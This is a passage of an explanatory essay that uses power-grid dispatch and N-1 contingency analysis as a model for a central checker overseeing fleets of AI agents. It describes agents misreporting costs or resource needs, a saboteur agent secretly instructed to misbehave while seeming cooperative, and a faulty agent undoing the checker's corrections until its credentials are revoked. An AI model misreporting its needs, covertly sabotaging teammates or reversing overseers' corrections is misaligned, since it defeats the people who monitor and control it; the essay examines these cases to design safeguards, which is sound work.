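A checker can enforce the limits without comparable costs, but it needs them to identify the best safe plan. In the triangle, cutting both plants back by the same proportion happens to produce the cheapest plan. But if plant B's power cost $55, that plan would cost $9,900 an hour, while running plant A at 120 megawatts and plant B at 60 would also be safe and would cost $9,300.

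Power plants all state their costs in dollars, but a coding agent's release and a purchasing agent's order have no common unit, so somebody has to create one. *Agora* (2026), an auction that assigns tasks to agents, calculates each bid as the agent's estimated chance of success minus a weighted combination of its price and speed. The designer chooses the weights, so the bids are comparable only if the company agrees with those choices. Agents may also lack accurate figures for their own costs. *IEMAS* (2026) points out that the cost, speed and quality of a language model's work are hard to determine in advance, so its auction uses predictions instead.

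Google has a working system that addresses this problem for teams of people. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system divides several hundred thousand specialized chips among teams that train AI models. Company administrators weight each business unit by its importance, and each unit gives its teams credits. An automated program bids for each team. About once a minute, software sets a price for each type of chip so that demand equals supply, and the bids and prices determine how many chips each team gets.

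Before the credit system, administrators negotiated the division of chips every three or six months. The credits are not tied to particular chips, so when Google adds or withdraws many chips, the prices change and nobody has to renegotiate. An administrator can favor a project by giving it more credits, without deciding which team should lose chips.

Sivan and colleagues report several thousand daily users and several billion chip-hours allocated so far. This is good evidence that a central calculation can divide computing among many competing users every minute. It is weaker evidence about a mixed fleet of AI agents, because training jobs tolerate interruption and all need the same kind of resource. The credits also reflect the administrators' judgment about which teams matter most, so they aren't an independent measure of value.

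### All-or-nothing actions

Dispatch works well because a plant can produce 100 megawatts instead of 120. Many of an agent's actions have no useful smaller version. Suppose a company has 100 hours of computing time for the night and three agents propose jobs:

| Job | Hours | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | 60 | $660 | $11 |
| Monthly accounts | 50 | $500 | $10 |
| Sales forecast | 50 | $450 | $9 |

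The linear method starts with the job that has the highest value per hour. It runs the tests in full and spends the remaining 40 hours on four fifths of the accounts, for a calculated value of $1,060. But unfinished accounts are worth nothing, so the company gets only $660. The best plan that runs only whole jobs is the accounts and the forecast, worth $950. It leaves out the tests, which the linear method ranked first.

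No price per hour leads to that plan, because the forecast is worth running only if an hour costs $9 or less, while the tests stay out only if it costs $11 or more. The linear method's shadow price of $10 for an extra hour is also misleading. The first nine extra hours add nothing, and the tenth adds $210 because the company can then run the tests and the accounts together.

With three jobs, a checker can try every combination. Each additional job doubles the number of combinations, so larger fleets would need the specialized methods that grid operators use for the same problem.

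A power plant is either on or off, and many plants can't run below some minimum output, so grid operators usually make two separate decisions. They choose which plants to start, often a day ahead, and then a calculation every five minutes adjusts the output of those that are running. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a set of simulated markets for training AI bidders, follows this arrangement. A company could similarly decide in the evening which jobs to run that night and adjust their speeds every few minutes, although this wouldn't help with actions that happen all at once.

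Prices don't fully handle on/off decisions on a grid either, since they may not cover a plant's startup cost. PJM makes extra payments, called uplift, to such plants. These totaled $765 million in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to Monitoring Analytics, but this was still only 1 percent of PJM's total billing. PJM also calculates prices separately from the dispatch. Its manual, as quoted in ps-wiki's *Energy Market*, describes a pricing run that relaxes the on/off restriction for certain plants that start quickly. This approximation is less of a problem on a grid, where one plant is a small part of the total, than in a fleet of agents where one job takes half the budget.

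Changes to shared data cause a different problem, because the result depends on the order in which they are made. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example run on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs a company's services. Three services were running a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while agent B had to prepare a test copy of one of them for a later release.

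Agent A listed the services before the copy existed. Agent B then made the copy from the service's current version, which was still faulty. Two seconds later, agent A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the faulty copy remained, ready to receive customers' traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. No resource was short, so a dispatch calculation would not have detected the problem.

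Databases have long prevented such errors by ensuring that the result is the same as if users had acted one at a time in some order. In one method, each user locks the data until they finish. In another, everyone proceeds, and the software cancels and restarts any work that relied on outdated data. Both are awkward for AI agents because locks last too long and restarts discard a lot of computation. *Position* (2026) notes that database transactions take microseconds, while a language model takes seconds to minutes.

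In ten tests by Lyu and colleagues where agents competed for the same data, locking was only 4 percent faster than running the agents one after another. Agents got stuck waiting for each other's locks an average of 0.81 times per trial. Restarting was 7 percent slower than running the agents one after another and used 83 percent more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With no coordination, only 13 percent of trials succeeded.

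The CoAgent system fixes an order at the start and notifies an agent when another agent's change may affect its work. The agent then repairs only the steps that depended on the old information. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running agents in turn, with nearly the same accuracy. The method relies on the agent to recognize which changes matter, and an inexpensive model misjudged this in 5 percent of trials. It also requires a way to undo each action, and a company can't undo an email that a customer has already read. A central checker would need a similar rule about order in addition to its limits on quantities.

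### Misreported offers

The dispatch calculation relies on the plants' offers, which their owners can inflate. In the triangle, the two lines can bring at most 200 megawatts into the city, so the city's own plant must supply the last 40 whatever it charges. If its owner offered $200 instead of $60, the outputs would stay the same and every line would remain within its limit, but the customers' bill would rise from $14,400 to $48,000 an hour. Plant A could also raise its offer, though only from $20 to almost $45, and still sell 100 megawatts, because replacing its output with plant B's would use too much of line B–C's capacity.

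Competition prevents this where several owners can supply the same power, but full transmission lines often divide a large market into small ones. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor for PJM, judged PJM's energy market competitive overall in 2025 but called the structure of its local markets "not competitive". The monitor stated in a presentation that "competitive outcomes are not automatic" and require effective rules against market power.

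PJM's main safeguard is the three pivotal supplier test. An owner fails if the market couldn't meet the demand without that owner and the two largest others. PJM can then replace the owner's asking price with an offer based on the plant's costs. The owner must calculate fuel costs by an approved method, and in June 2026 a committee was considering changes to the penalties for breaking these rules, according to PJM (2026). The monitor is independent of both the plant owners and PJM's management, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can enforce the rules.

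The safeguards have gaps. Since 2024, Monitoring Analytics has recommended that PJM use cost-based offers for every plant that fails the test. By April 2026, PJM had not adopted that recommendation or a 2018 recommendation to stop paying uplift to plants that don't follow their instructions.

AI agents can misreport too, and developers sometimes design them to do so. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents bid for tasks in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. Each agent estimates what a task is worth and multiplies that estimate by a factor it adjusts after wins and losses. An agent that values a task at 10 might learn to bid 8, and an auctioneer who sees only the bid can't recover the agent's estimate.

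Misreporting can waste resources even under simple rules. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tests language models on a rule that divides a resource in proportion to bids. Under this rule, bids of 30 and 10 for 100 units would yield 75 and 25 units. Earlier theoretical work showed that if participants take into account their own effect on the price, the group can lose up to a quarter of the achievable value.

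A fleet of specialized agents would probably resemble the triangle more than a large competitive market, because a company may have only one agent that can do a given job. The closest counterpart to a cost-based offer would be the checker's own estimate, based on similar past jobs, of what a job needs and is worth. A company has an advantage over PJM here because it owns the agents and can inspect their bidding rules. Fines, however, would do little to deter an agent unless its developers had trained it to avoid them.

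False quantities are more dangerous than false prices. If the city's plant exaggerates its price, customers lose money, but this doesn't overload the lines. If an agent says a job needs 30 hours of computing and it takes 60, the checker may approve a combination of jobs that exceeds the limit. The checker would therefore need to measure each job's use and be able to stop the job when it reaches the approved amount. For jobs that can't be stopped halfway, it would have to keep some capacity in reserve.

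## Checking that the plan survives the loss of any one part

The cheapest plan for the three-bus triangle keeps every line within its normal rating, yet a single line failure could black out the city. Economic dispatch does not account for this danger because its limits apply only to the grid in its current state. The N-1 test adds limits for the grid after each listed failure. The resulting plan usually costs more every hour, even when nothing fails. A company could run a similar test on its AI agents, though it would work much better for agents that stop than for agents that keep working toward the wrong goal.

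### Testing one failure at a time

The software starts from a list of contingencies. For a grid with several thousand buses, the list can have more than 5,000 entries for single losses alone, according to Balu and colleagues. Each entry lists either a component or the circuit breakers that would open. Listing the breakers is more accurate because one fault can disconnect several pieces of equipment. For each entry, the software predicts the flows after the failure and compares them with the lines' emergency ratings. It then ranks the violations and sends the operator an alert that lists the lost component, the overloaded line and the size of the overload. To prevent the violations, the dispatch software adds limits and calculates a different plan.

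Suppose each line in the triangle has a normal rating of 100 megawatts and an emergency rating of 120. Under economic dispatch, plant A supplies 100 megawatts, plant B supplies 100, and plant C, in the city, supplies 40. If line A–C fails, plant A's power can reach the city only through B, so line B–C has to carry all 200 megawatts from plants A and B, 80 more than its emergency rating. Line B–C would probably disconnect too, leaving the city with 40 megawatts of generation for a load of 240.

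On a large grid, solving the whole network again for every failure takes time. A shortcut is the line outage distribution factor, the share of a failed line's flow that moves to another line. If fₘ and fₖ are the flows on lines m and k before the failure, the flow on line m after the loss of line k is

fₘ + Lₘₖfₖ

where Lₘₖ is the factor. Engineers derive it from the power transfer distribution factors that dispatch already uses, as *Dual theory of transmission line outages* (2016) explains. One way to do this is to leave line k in the model and imagine an extra transfer of T megawatts from one end of it to the other. If T equals the total flow on line k, the line exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid, which then behaves as if the line were gone. Let hₖₖ be the share of the transfer that travels over line k itself, and hₘₖ the share that travels over line m. Then

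- fₖ + hₖₖT = T, so T = fₖ / (1 − hₖₖ)
- Lₘₖ = hₘₖ / (1 − hₖₖ)

In the triangle, two thirds of a transfer from A to C travels over line A–C, and one third goes through B. The factor for line B–C is therefore (1/3) / (1 − 2/3) = 1, and its flow after A–C fails is 100 + 1 × 100 = 200 megawatts. All the lost flow moves to the path through B because it is the only one left, whereas on a grid with many paths the flow would divide among them. A factor can also be negative, which means the rerouted power flows against the positive direction on the other line. If losing a line would split the grid in two, hₖₖ is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the software must handle that case separately.

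The factors depend on the grid's layout, not on the dispatch, so software can reuse them until the layout changes. Like the rest of the DC approximation, they leave out voltages.

### The security-constrained formula

With m for the line that the software is watching, k for the line that fails and Eₘ for an emergency rating, the dispatch problem becomes

minimize Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ

subject to

- Σᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ dᵢ
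- −Fₘ ≤ fₘ ≤ Fₘ for every line m
- −Eₘ ≤ fₘ + Lₘₖfₖ ≤ Eₘ for every listed failure k and every other line m
- pᵢᵐⁱⁿ ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ for every plant i

where fₘ = Σᵢ Hₘᵢ(pᵢ − dᵢ), as before. Only the third condition is new. *PyPSA* (2017), which describes a software package for studying power systems, adds the same kind of limit for each pair of lines. Each output pᵢ has one value that must work in every case. The flows differ from one failure to the next, but the plan is the same.

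For the triangle, the new condition produces six limits. They reduce to one, because losing either line into the city puts the combined output of plants A and B on the other:

a + b ≤ 120

The cheapest plan that satisfies it is 120 megawatts from plant A, none from plant B and 120 from plant C, at $9,600 an hour. Running plants A and B at a and b megawatts saves 40a + 30b dollars an hour compared with running only plant C, which costs $14,400 an hour. The saving equals 10a + 30(a + b), which can't exceed 1,200 + 3,600 = 4,800, so no plan can cost less than $14,400 − $4,800 = $9,600 an hour.

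The table gives the size of the flow on each line, in megawatts.

| Line lost | Cheapest plan: A–C | Cheapest plan: B–C | Cheapest plan: A–B | Secure plan: A–C | Secure plan: B–C | Secure plan: A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| A–C | – | 200 | 100 | – | 120 | 120 |
| B–C | 200 | – | 100 | 120 | – | 0 |
| A–B | 100 | 100 | – | 120 | 0 | – |

Security therefore costs $2,200 an hour, or 30 percent of the cheapest plan's cost. Raising the emergency rating of line B–C alone wouldn't change the plan or reduce this cost, because losing B–C would still put everything on line A–C. Raising both lines' emergency ratings by a megawatt would save $30 an hour.

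Larger grids usually have more ways around a failure. *Applications of Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flows*, by Capitanescu, Glavic and colleagues, calculates the cost of security for a 60-bus test grid with 12 listed contingencies. Generation cost $9,560 an hour when the plan ignored the contingencies and $10,126 when it had to survive any one of them, an increase of about 6 percent. Only three of the 12 affected the result, so a calculation with those three alone would have given the same plan. Software can therefore add limits only for the failures that cause violations, solve again, and repeat the full test until it finds no new violations.

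Plant A and plant B each originally requested 120 megawatts, and either request passes the N-1 test alone. With only one plant sending power, no line failure puts more than 120 megawatts on any line. Approving both requests is still unsafe, and a gate that checked them one at a time would again make the result depend on the order. It would lead to the $9,600 plan if plant A asked first and to a $10,800 plan if plant B did.

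### Losing a generator

When a generator fails, the others have to replace its output. The secure plan relies on plant C for 120 megawatts. Plant A is already at its maximum, so if plant C fails, plant B must go from 0 to 120. Lines A–C and B–C then each carry 120 megawatts, which is within their emergency ratings but above their normal ones. The plan passes if plant B is already running and can increase its output fast enough. Even then, the operator would soon have to cut the city's load by 40 megawatts or find that much power there, because the two lines can deliver only 200 megawatts at their normal ratings.

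Under the cheapest plan, losing plant C leads to the same flows, but plants A and B would each need to add only 20 megawatts. The secure plan protects the grid against a line failure, but in doing so makes it more dependent on a fast response to a generator failure.

To include such failures in the formula, engineers need a rule for how the remaining plants share the lost output. *Managing Flexibility in Multi-Area Power Systems* (2014) assumes that they share it in proportion to their capacity. Let sᵢⱼ be the share of plant j's output that plant i takes over, and Gₘⱼ the resulting change in flow on line m for each megawatt lost. For every listed loss of a plant j, the formula then also requires

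- −Eₘ ≤ fₘ + Gₘⱼpⱼ ≤ Eₘ for every line m
- pᵢ + sᵢⱼpⱼ ≤ pᵢᵐᵃˣ for every remaining plant i

Plants A and B have equal capacity, so each would have to replace half of plant C's output. Plant A can't do this if it is already producing 120 megawatts. The cheapest plan that meets all the conditions takes 60 megawatts each from plants A and B and 120 from plant C, and costs $10,200 an hour. The secure plan therefore protected only against the failures on its list, and only under a particular assumption about plant B.

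### Screening and masking

Most failures on a real grid cause no violation, so to save time, operators may run a fast approximate test first (contingency screening) and calculate only the worst cases in full. Some use a fixed list of cases they know from experience to be dangerous. Balu and colleagues warned that an assumption behind such a list may stop being true as conditions change.

Another method builds the list again for each run. Ejebe and Wollenberg (1979), in *Automatic Contingency Selection*, ranked failures by their expected severity, tested them from the top down, and stopped when the severity fell below a threshold. The ranking typically uses a performance index, a single number for how heavily a failure would load the whole grid:

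PI = Σₘ wₘ(|fₘ| / Fₘ)^α

Here fₘ is the flow on line m after the failure, Fₘ is the line's limit, wₘ is a weight that the operator chooses, and α is an exponent greater than 1. Adding the terms for all lines into one number can hide a serious overload behind many small ones, an error that engineers call masking. The table shows three invented failures on a grid with five lines, each with a weight of 1.

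| Failure | Loading afterwards | PI with α = 2 | PI with α = 4 | PI with α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Five lines at 105% of their limits | 5.51 | 6.08 | 6.70 |
| Y | One line at 150%, four at 50% | 3.25 | 5.31 | 11.45 |
| Z | Five lines at 95% | 4.51 | 4.07 | 3.68 |

With an exponent of 2, failure Y ranks last, below failure Z, which breaks no limit. A program that tested failures in ranked order and stopped at the first harmless one would never test Y. Larger exponents give more weight to the worst line, and an exponent of 6 produces the right ranking. But if the grid had nine lines and failure X put all of them at 105 percent, X would outrank Y again.

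Engineers have worked on this since the first rankings appeared. Mikolinnas and Wollenberg, in *An advanced contingency selection algorithm*, reported that problems in the earlier method had occasionally misordered cases. Schäfer and Verstege (1990), in *Adaptive procedure for masking effect compensation in contingency selection algorithms*, developed a correction that uses the control center's repeated cycle of analysis. A program can also avoid masking by ranking failures by their worst single overload, but this requires calculating the individual flows, which takes longer than estimating the index directly.

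Halpin, Fischl and Fink (1984) judged screening methods by how many dangerous cases they captured and how many false alarms they raised. Capturing more dangerous cases still means accepting more false alarms. In *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025), only about 3 percent of roughly 152,000 simulated scenarios had any consequences, so perfect screening would have made the analysis 20 times as fast. The actual screen made it 1.94 times as fast. A looser setting made it 3.5 times as fast but missed 16.6 percent of the total risk.

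Screens based on machine learning can fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) tested this on a large grid model after a controller had changed the operating conditions. Skipping every case that the learned model classified as safe gave a violation rate of 33.5 percent, when the permitted risk was 15 percent. Adding a 10 percent safety margin made no difference, and a threshold set from historical data did worse, at 67.1 percent. The paper's method, which audits the screen and verifies more cases when necessary, had a rate of 1.1 percent. This is a reason not to rely on a screen trained on last month's activity when checking AI agents, since the agents keep changing the systems they work on.

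Screening isn't always necessary. A benchmark in lightsim2grid's *Contingency Analysis* solved 177 single-line failures on a small test grid in about 11 milliseconds, using an ordinary laptop processor.

### Paying in advance or responding afterwards

The formula so far is preventive, because the plan must survive every listed failure without a new dispatch. A corrective version lets the operator change the plants' outputs after the failure. It replaces the single output pᵢ with a separate output pᵢᵏ for each failure k and adds the condition

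|pᵢᵏ − pᵢ| ≤ Rᵢ

where Rᵢ is how far plant i can move in the time available. If every Rᵢ is zero, this becomes the preventive version again.

Suppose the triangle's lines could carry 150 megawatts for five minutes, and each plant could change its output by 30 megawatts in that time. Plants A and B could then together send up to 150 megawatts. The cheapest plan would be 120 from plant A, 30 from plant B and 90 from plant C, at $8,700 an hour. If line A–C failed, line B–C would carry 150 megawatts until plant B shut down and plant C made up the difference. This plan would cost $900 an hour less than the preventive plan, but a second failure could follow if there were no response within five minutes. In 2003 FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to respond to the loss of its first line, but its operators didn't know the line was out.

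On the 60-bus grid, Capitanescu and colleagues allowed each generator to move by a tenth of its range after a failure. The cost fell to $9,619 an hour, only $59 more than with no security. They noted that the preventive version may have no solution under stressed conditions.

Neither version accounts for how likely a failure is. A risk-based criterion multiplies the damage from each failure by its probability. Suppose that under the cheapest plan, losing either line into the city would black it out for four hours, and that each megawatt-hour not supplied costs society $10,000. The blackout would cost $9.6 million, so spending $2,200 an hour to prevent it is worthwhile if one of the lines fails more often than about once every six months. An operator using this criterion might accept the cheapest plan in calm weather and switch to the secure plan when a storm approaches.

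The choice of criterion can change which failure looks most urgent. In *Contingency Ranking in Power Systems Via Reliability Rates*, Ferrandon Cervantes, Kazemtabrizi and Troffaes ranked line failures on a 73-bus test grid. The loss of line 103 ranked first by severity alone, but the loss of branch 84 ranked first when they multiplied severity by probability. *A Fast and Scalable Iterative Solution* (2024) includes failure probabilities in the dispatch calculation, so that the software minimizes the expected cost of generation, redispatch and disconnected customers.

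The deterministic N-1 rule needs no probabilities, and anyone can check whether a plan satisfies it. But it gives a line in a thunderstorm the same weight as a line in fine weather. Ferrandon Cervantes and colleagues drew 10,000 random states of their grid and found 713 with one branch out and 33 with two or more, which supports the focus on single failures. However, their calculation treats failures as independent, although one cause can disable many parts at once.

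A deterministic list is probably the better starting point for AI agents. Utilities can estimate a line's failure rate from years of records, but a company that has just replaced the model behind its agents has no such records for the new model, and the old model's error rate may not apply to it.

### Four ways an agent can fail

A checker for AI agents would need its own contingency list. The list might include an agent stopping, repeating an action, returning wrong output, or pursuing a wrong goal. It would also include lost tools and servers, but these are closer to ordinary outages.

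Suppose a company has a monthly purchasing limit of $100,000 and has already committed $60,000. Its purchasing agent proposes an order for $25,000, which would bring the total to $85,000. The agent can also place orders of up to $5,000 without review, at most one a minute. The company needs ten minutes to notice a problem and revoke the agent's credentials. The table gives the total after each failure.

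| Contingency | What happens | Total committed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops | It never sends the order | $60,000 |
| It repeats an action | It sends the order twice | $110,000 |
| It returns wrong output | It orders ten times the intended quantity | $310,000 |
| It pursues a wrong goal | It sends the order, then ten small orders that nobody wanted | $135,000 |

The order passes the basic test but fails the N-1 test in three of the four cases. Simple software could prevent two of these failures by rejecting duplicates and checking the final amount against the approved one. To survive the third, the wrong goal, the company would have to revoke the credentials within three minutes or lower the limit on unreviewed orders to $1,500. The gap between planned and permitted spending would then work like the gap between a line's normal and emergency ratings. This example is an inference from how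 the grid works, and its figures are invented.

A wrong goal differs from an outage because the agent keeps acting. When a line fails, its power moves to other lines almost at once, and the line does nothing further. The checker has to predict one new state. If f̂ is the checker's model, x the present state and S the set of safe states, then for a faulty agent it would have to show that

f̂(x, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) ∈ S

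for every sequence of actions that the agent's permissions allow before somebody disconnects it. An agent with 20 possible actions and time for ten of them has about 10 trillion such sequences. The checker couldn't test them individually and would need an upper bound on the damage, as in the spending example. Many harms have no such simple bound.

If the checker moves a job to another server, a faulty scheduling agent with valid credentials may respond by moving it back. Revoking its credentials stops it from acting on the wrong goal, much as a circuit breaker stops a short circuit by cutting the power. The damage it has already done remains, and the fleet must be able to continue without that agent.

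Computer scientists call it a Byzantine fault when a component behaves arbitrarily instead of stopping. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) studies these faults in groups of language-model agents and finds that such agents handle them more reliably than traditional software agents do. In its method, agents give more weight to messages from more credible agents. This helps a group agree on an answer, but it doesn't stop an agent from acting alone.

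### Experiments with one faulty agent

The closest published experiment to an N-1 test of agents is by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent in each of six multi-agent systems produce subtle errors, without telling the other agents. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts, each scored from 0 to 100. On average, systems that passed work along a chain lost 23.7 points, groups in which all agents talked to one another lost 10.5, and hierarchies lost 5.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchies' advantage to a senior agent that sees several versions of the same answer. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models.

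A larger experiment seems to contradict this ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a study of more than 29,000 runs, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lost, delayed, duplicated or corrupted messages between agents. Flat groups completed 53.0 percent of tasks under these faults, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3 percent. Most of the difference arose when a fault hit the final handoff of evidence. In the flat groups, the agent making the decision could often get the evidence by another route.

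Both results are consistent with the triangle. A system survives a failure when a second path exists, whatever its structure is called. In Huang's hierarchies, several agents worked on the same subtask, and in Zhou's flat groups, several routes carried the same evidence. A fleet of specialists may have neither form of backup. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a test in which an agent crashes and a coordinator should reassign its task, which works only if another agent can do the job.

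Repeated actions look like the easiest failure to contain, at least when the actions are messages. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injected 15 types of fault into three agent systems. When agents were flooded with copies of a message or messages were sent in circles, MetaGPT, whose software removes duplicates before any agent sees them, still completed more than 93 percent of the tasks it had completed without faults. When correct facts were replaced with plausible false ones, that figure fell to 45 percent with GPT-5 and 23 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The test did not cover duplicate payments, which are more dangerous than duplicate messages.

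Wrong output is often hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues found that 20.7 percent of failures with complete records gave no immediate signal, compared with 76.2 percent when part of a message was missing. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) simulated hardware faults by flipping two random bits in a model's weights in more than 4,300 runs. Agents could recover from faulty output with some extra work, but a few faults caused meaningful errors while the agent otherwise behaved normally. Grid contingency software has a record of which line it removed, whereas a contingency in a live fleet of agents may go undetected by the checker.

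The best evidence on agents with the wrong goal comes from a cooking game. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had four agents prepare soups together in a version of *Overcooked* over 720 three-minute episodes. In most episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30 percent of the time while staying cooperative in the chat. It might promise one job and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients on distant tables.

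The teammates nearly always identified the faulty agent, but this didn't reliably help. When the agent misplaced ingredients, its teammates named it in 97 percent of episodes, but someone named it and described the problem in the same message in only 31 percent, and the teams showed no clear recovery. Teams did recover from the agent that broke its promises, often because a teammate took over the neglected job. In that case, 61 percent of episodes had a message that both named the agent and described the problem. No one could remove the faulty agent, so the experiment shows what a team can do without anything like a circuit breaker.

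Heo and colleagues also found that instructing agents to identify who was causing a problem helped in the hardest case but reduced the output of teams with no faulty member by 37.5 percent. As in the triangle, protection has a drawback even when nothing goes wrong. A checker outside the team might reduce output less, since the agents could concentrate on their work, but the study did not test one.

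A saboteur doesn't always do much harm. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or at sea. One member was instructed to push for the worst possible ranking, but the teams' results barely suffered, probably because compromise within the group diluted that member's influence. Those teams discussed the problem and produced one joint answer, whereas a purchasing agent with its own credentials can place an order without its colleagues' agreement. The duration of a fault also matters. The 2026 paper on AgentChaos, a tool for injecting faults into agents, reports that persistent faults override the advantages of better-designed systems.

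None of these experiments applies the full N-1 test to a fleet. Most break one chosen agent or message in a benchmark task and report the group's average success rate. The grid's test removes every listed part in turn and rejects the plan if any removal causes a violation. It also checks the plan for the next few minutes before anyone carries it out, whereas the experiments measure a system's general resilience. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues for the grid's contingency planning as a model of discipline for AI agents but does not test the idea on a fleet.

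Some of the tools for this exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can delay a chosen handoff between agents and trace whether the resulting problem stays local or spreads. To turn this into an N-1 test, a company would need a copy of its systems in which agents could fail without doing real damage. The checker would run the proposed plan there once for each failure on the list, and release it only if every run stayed within the limits. An agent may behave differently each time, so one successful run would be weaker evidence than one power flow calculation, and the checker might have to repeat each case many times.

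## Preparing for failures that strike many agents at once

The N-1 test removes one component at a time because engineers expect most failures to be unrelated. Suppose two power plants each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are unrelated, both plants fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if a tenth of each plant's failures come from a cause that disables both, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as high. Engineers call the loss of both plants to one cause a common-cause failure. Such failures matter for AI agents because a company may run all its agents on the same model.

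### The same average, different risks

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. The table compares agents that fail independently with agents that fail only through one fault they all share.

| Outcome on a given day | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| At least one agent fails | 63% | 1% |
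| At least ten agents fail | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| All 100 agents fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Five spare agents would be enough on all but about one day in 1,900 if agents failed independently, but sp ​ares on the same model would also fail if the fault were shared.

Most real fleets lie somewhere between these cases. If n agents each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

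np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the variance about 11 times as large as it would be with independent failures.

When agents fail independently, at least one of them is much more likely to fail than when they tend to fail together. If a single faulty agent can do irreparable harm, running agents on many different models may therefore increase the danger. A company needs limits on what any one agent can do, as well as a plan for losing many at once.

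### South Australia, September 28, 2016

South Australia's grid met the N-1 rule on the afternoon of September 28, 2016, but at 4:18 p.m. the whole state lost power, affecting about 850,000 customers. According to the final report of the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the state had been using 1,826 megawatts, with 883 from wind farms, 330 from gas plants, and 613 from connections to neighboring Victoria. AEMO had prepared for the sudden loss of about 260 megawatts from a group of wind farms at Lake Bonney, because a single line connected them to the grid.

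Two tornadoes then damaged three transmission lines at places about 170 kilometers apart. Short circuits made the voltage dip six times in about 90 seconds. Wind turbines are supposed to ride through such dips, staying connected and helping the voltage recover, and at first they did. But many also had a feature that counted the dips to protect the turbine from mechanical stress and overheating. If the count exceeded a preset limit within two minutes, the turbine disconnected, stopped or reduced its output.

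| Wind farms | Dips allowed in two minutes | Dips counted | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallett, Hallett Hill, The Bluff, North Brown Hill, Clements Gap | 2 | 3 | 198 MW |
| Hornsdale, Snowtown North, Snowtown South | 5 | 6 | 194 MW |
| Waterloo | 10 | 6 | 26 MW, temporarily |

A ninth wind farm lost output because its turbines recover slowly after each dip. Together, the nine farms lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. Imports from Victoria rose to fill the gap, and less than a second later a protection system disconnected the main link between the states, removing about 900 megawatts more. The frequency then fell too fast for automatic load shedding to stop it.

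AEMO had not known about the dip counters, which did not appear in the simulation models that wind farm owners had submitted. Nobody had reported a problem with repeated dips before. AEMO's simulations indicated that without the loss of wind power, South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria and avoided the blackout, even with a further 200 megawatts removed because of high winds. AEMO could not rule out that some later event would have caused a blackout anyway.

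The contingency list included the Lake Bonney farms because they shared a line, but no map of the wires could have shown the software feature that the other farms had in common.

The problem extended beyond wind power. In a statement that the state's treasurer read to parliament, AEMO's head, Dr Marxsen, listed earlier disturbances involving coal and gas plants. He said the common element was that complex control software had failed to keep generators running through voltage disturbances (South Australian Hansard, 2017).

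### Great Britain, August 9, 2019

A shared setting among small generators on local networks also contributed to a blackout in Great Britain. The *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, describes how lightning struck a transmission line and equipment cleared the fault within a tenth of a second. Small generators totaling about 150 megawatts disconnected at once. Almost simultaneously, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 megawatts and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant lost 244.

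These losses made the frequency fall faster than 0.125 hertz per second. Many older small generators were set to shut down when the frequency fell that fast, because such a fall can mean they have been cut off from the main grid. An estimated 350 to 430 megawatts disconnected unnecessarily for this reason. By then the grid had lost about 1,500 megawatts, but the operator had reserves for only 1,000. More generators failed as the frequency fell further, and automatic equipment disconnected 1.15 million customers. All had power again within 45 minutes.

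National Grid ESO, the system operator, called the event "extremely rare and unexpected". Ofgem concluded that Hornsea, one of the two large plants that failed, had reacted to the lightning strike, and that the other, Little Barford, probably had too. Two such failures would be rare if they were unrelated, but these probably had a common cause. Small generators lost between 1,300 and 1,500 megawatts over the whole event, possibly more than the large plants did.

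The small generators' shutdowns were also part of a cascade. The first losses lowered the frequency, which then triggered the same setting at many sites. A cascade can therefore start from a common cause and can also expose a shared weakness.

### How grid operators prepare

A list of 5,000 components contains about 12.5 million pairs, so operators add to their contingency lists only combinations with a plausible shared cause, such as circuits on the same towers, which the NPCC criteria include. AEMO calls an event "credible" if it is reasonably possible in normal operation, and the grid must be able to survive every credible event.

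The list can also change with conditions. When a bushfire approaches a corridor containing several lines, AEMO can reclassify the loss of all of them as credible. It then limits power flows in advance, which may make electricity more expensive.

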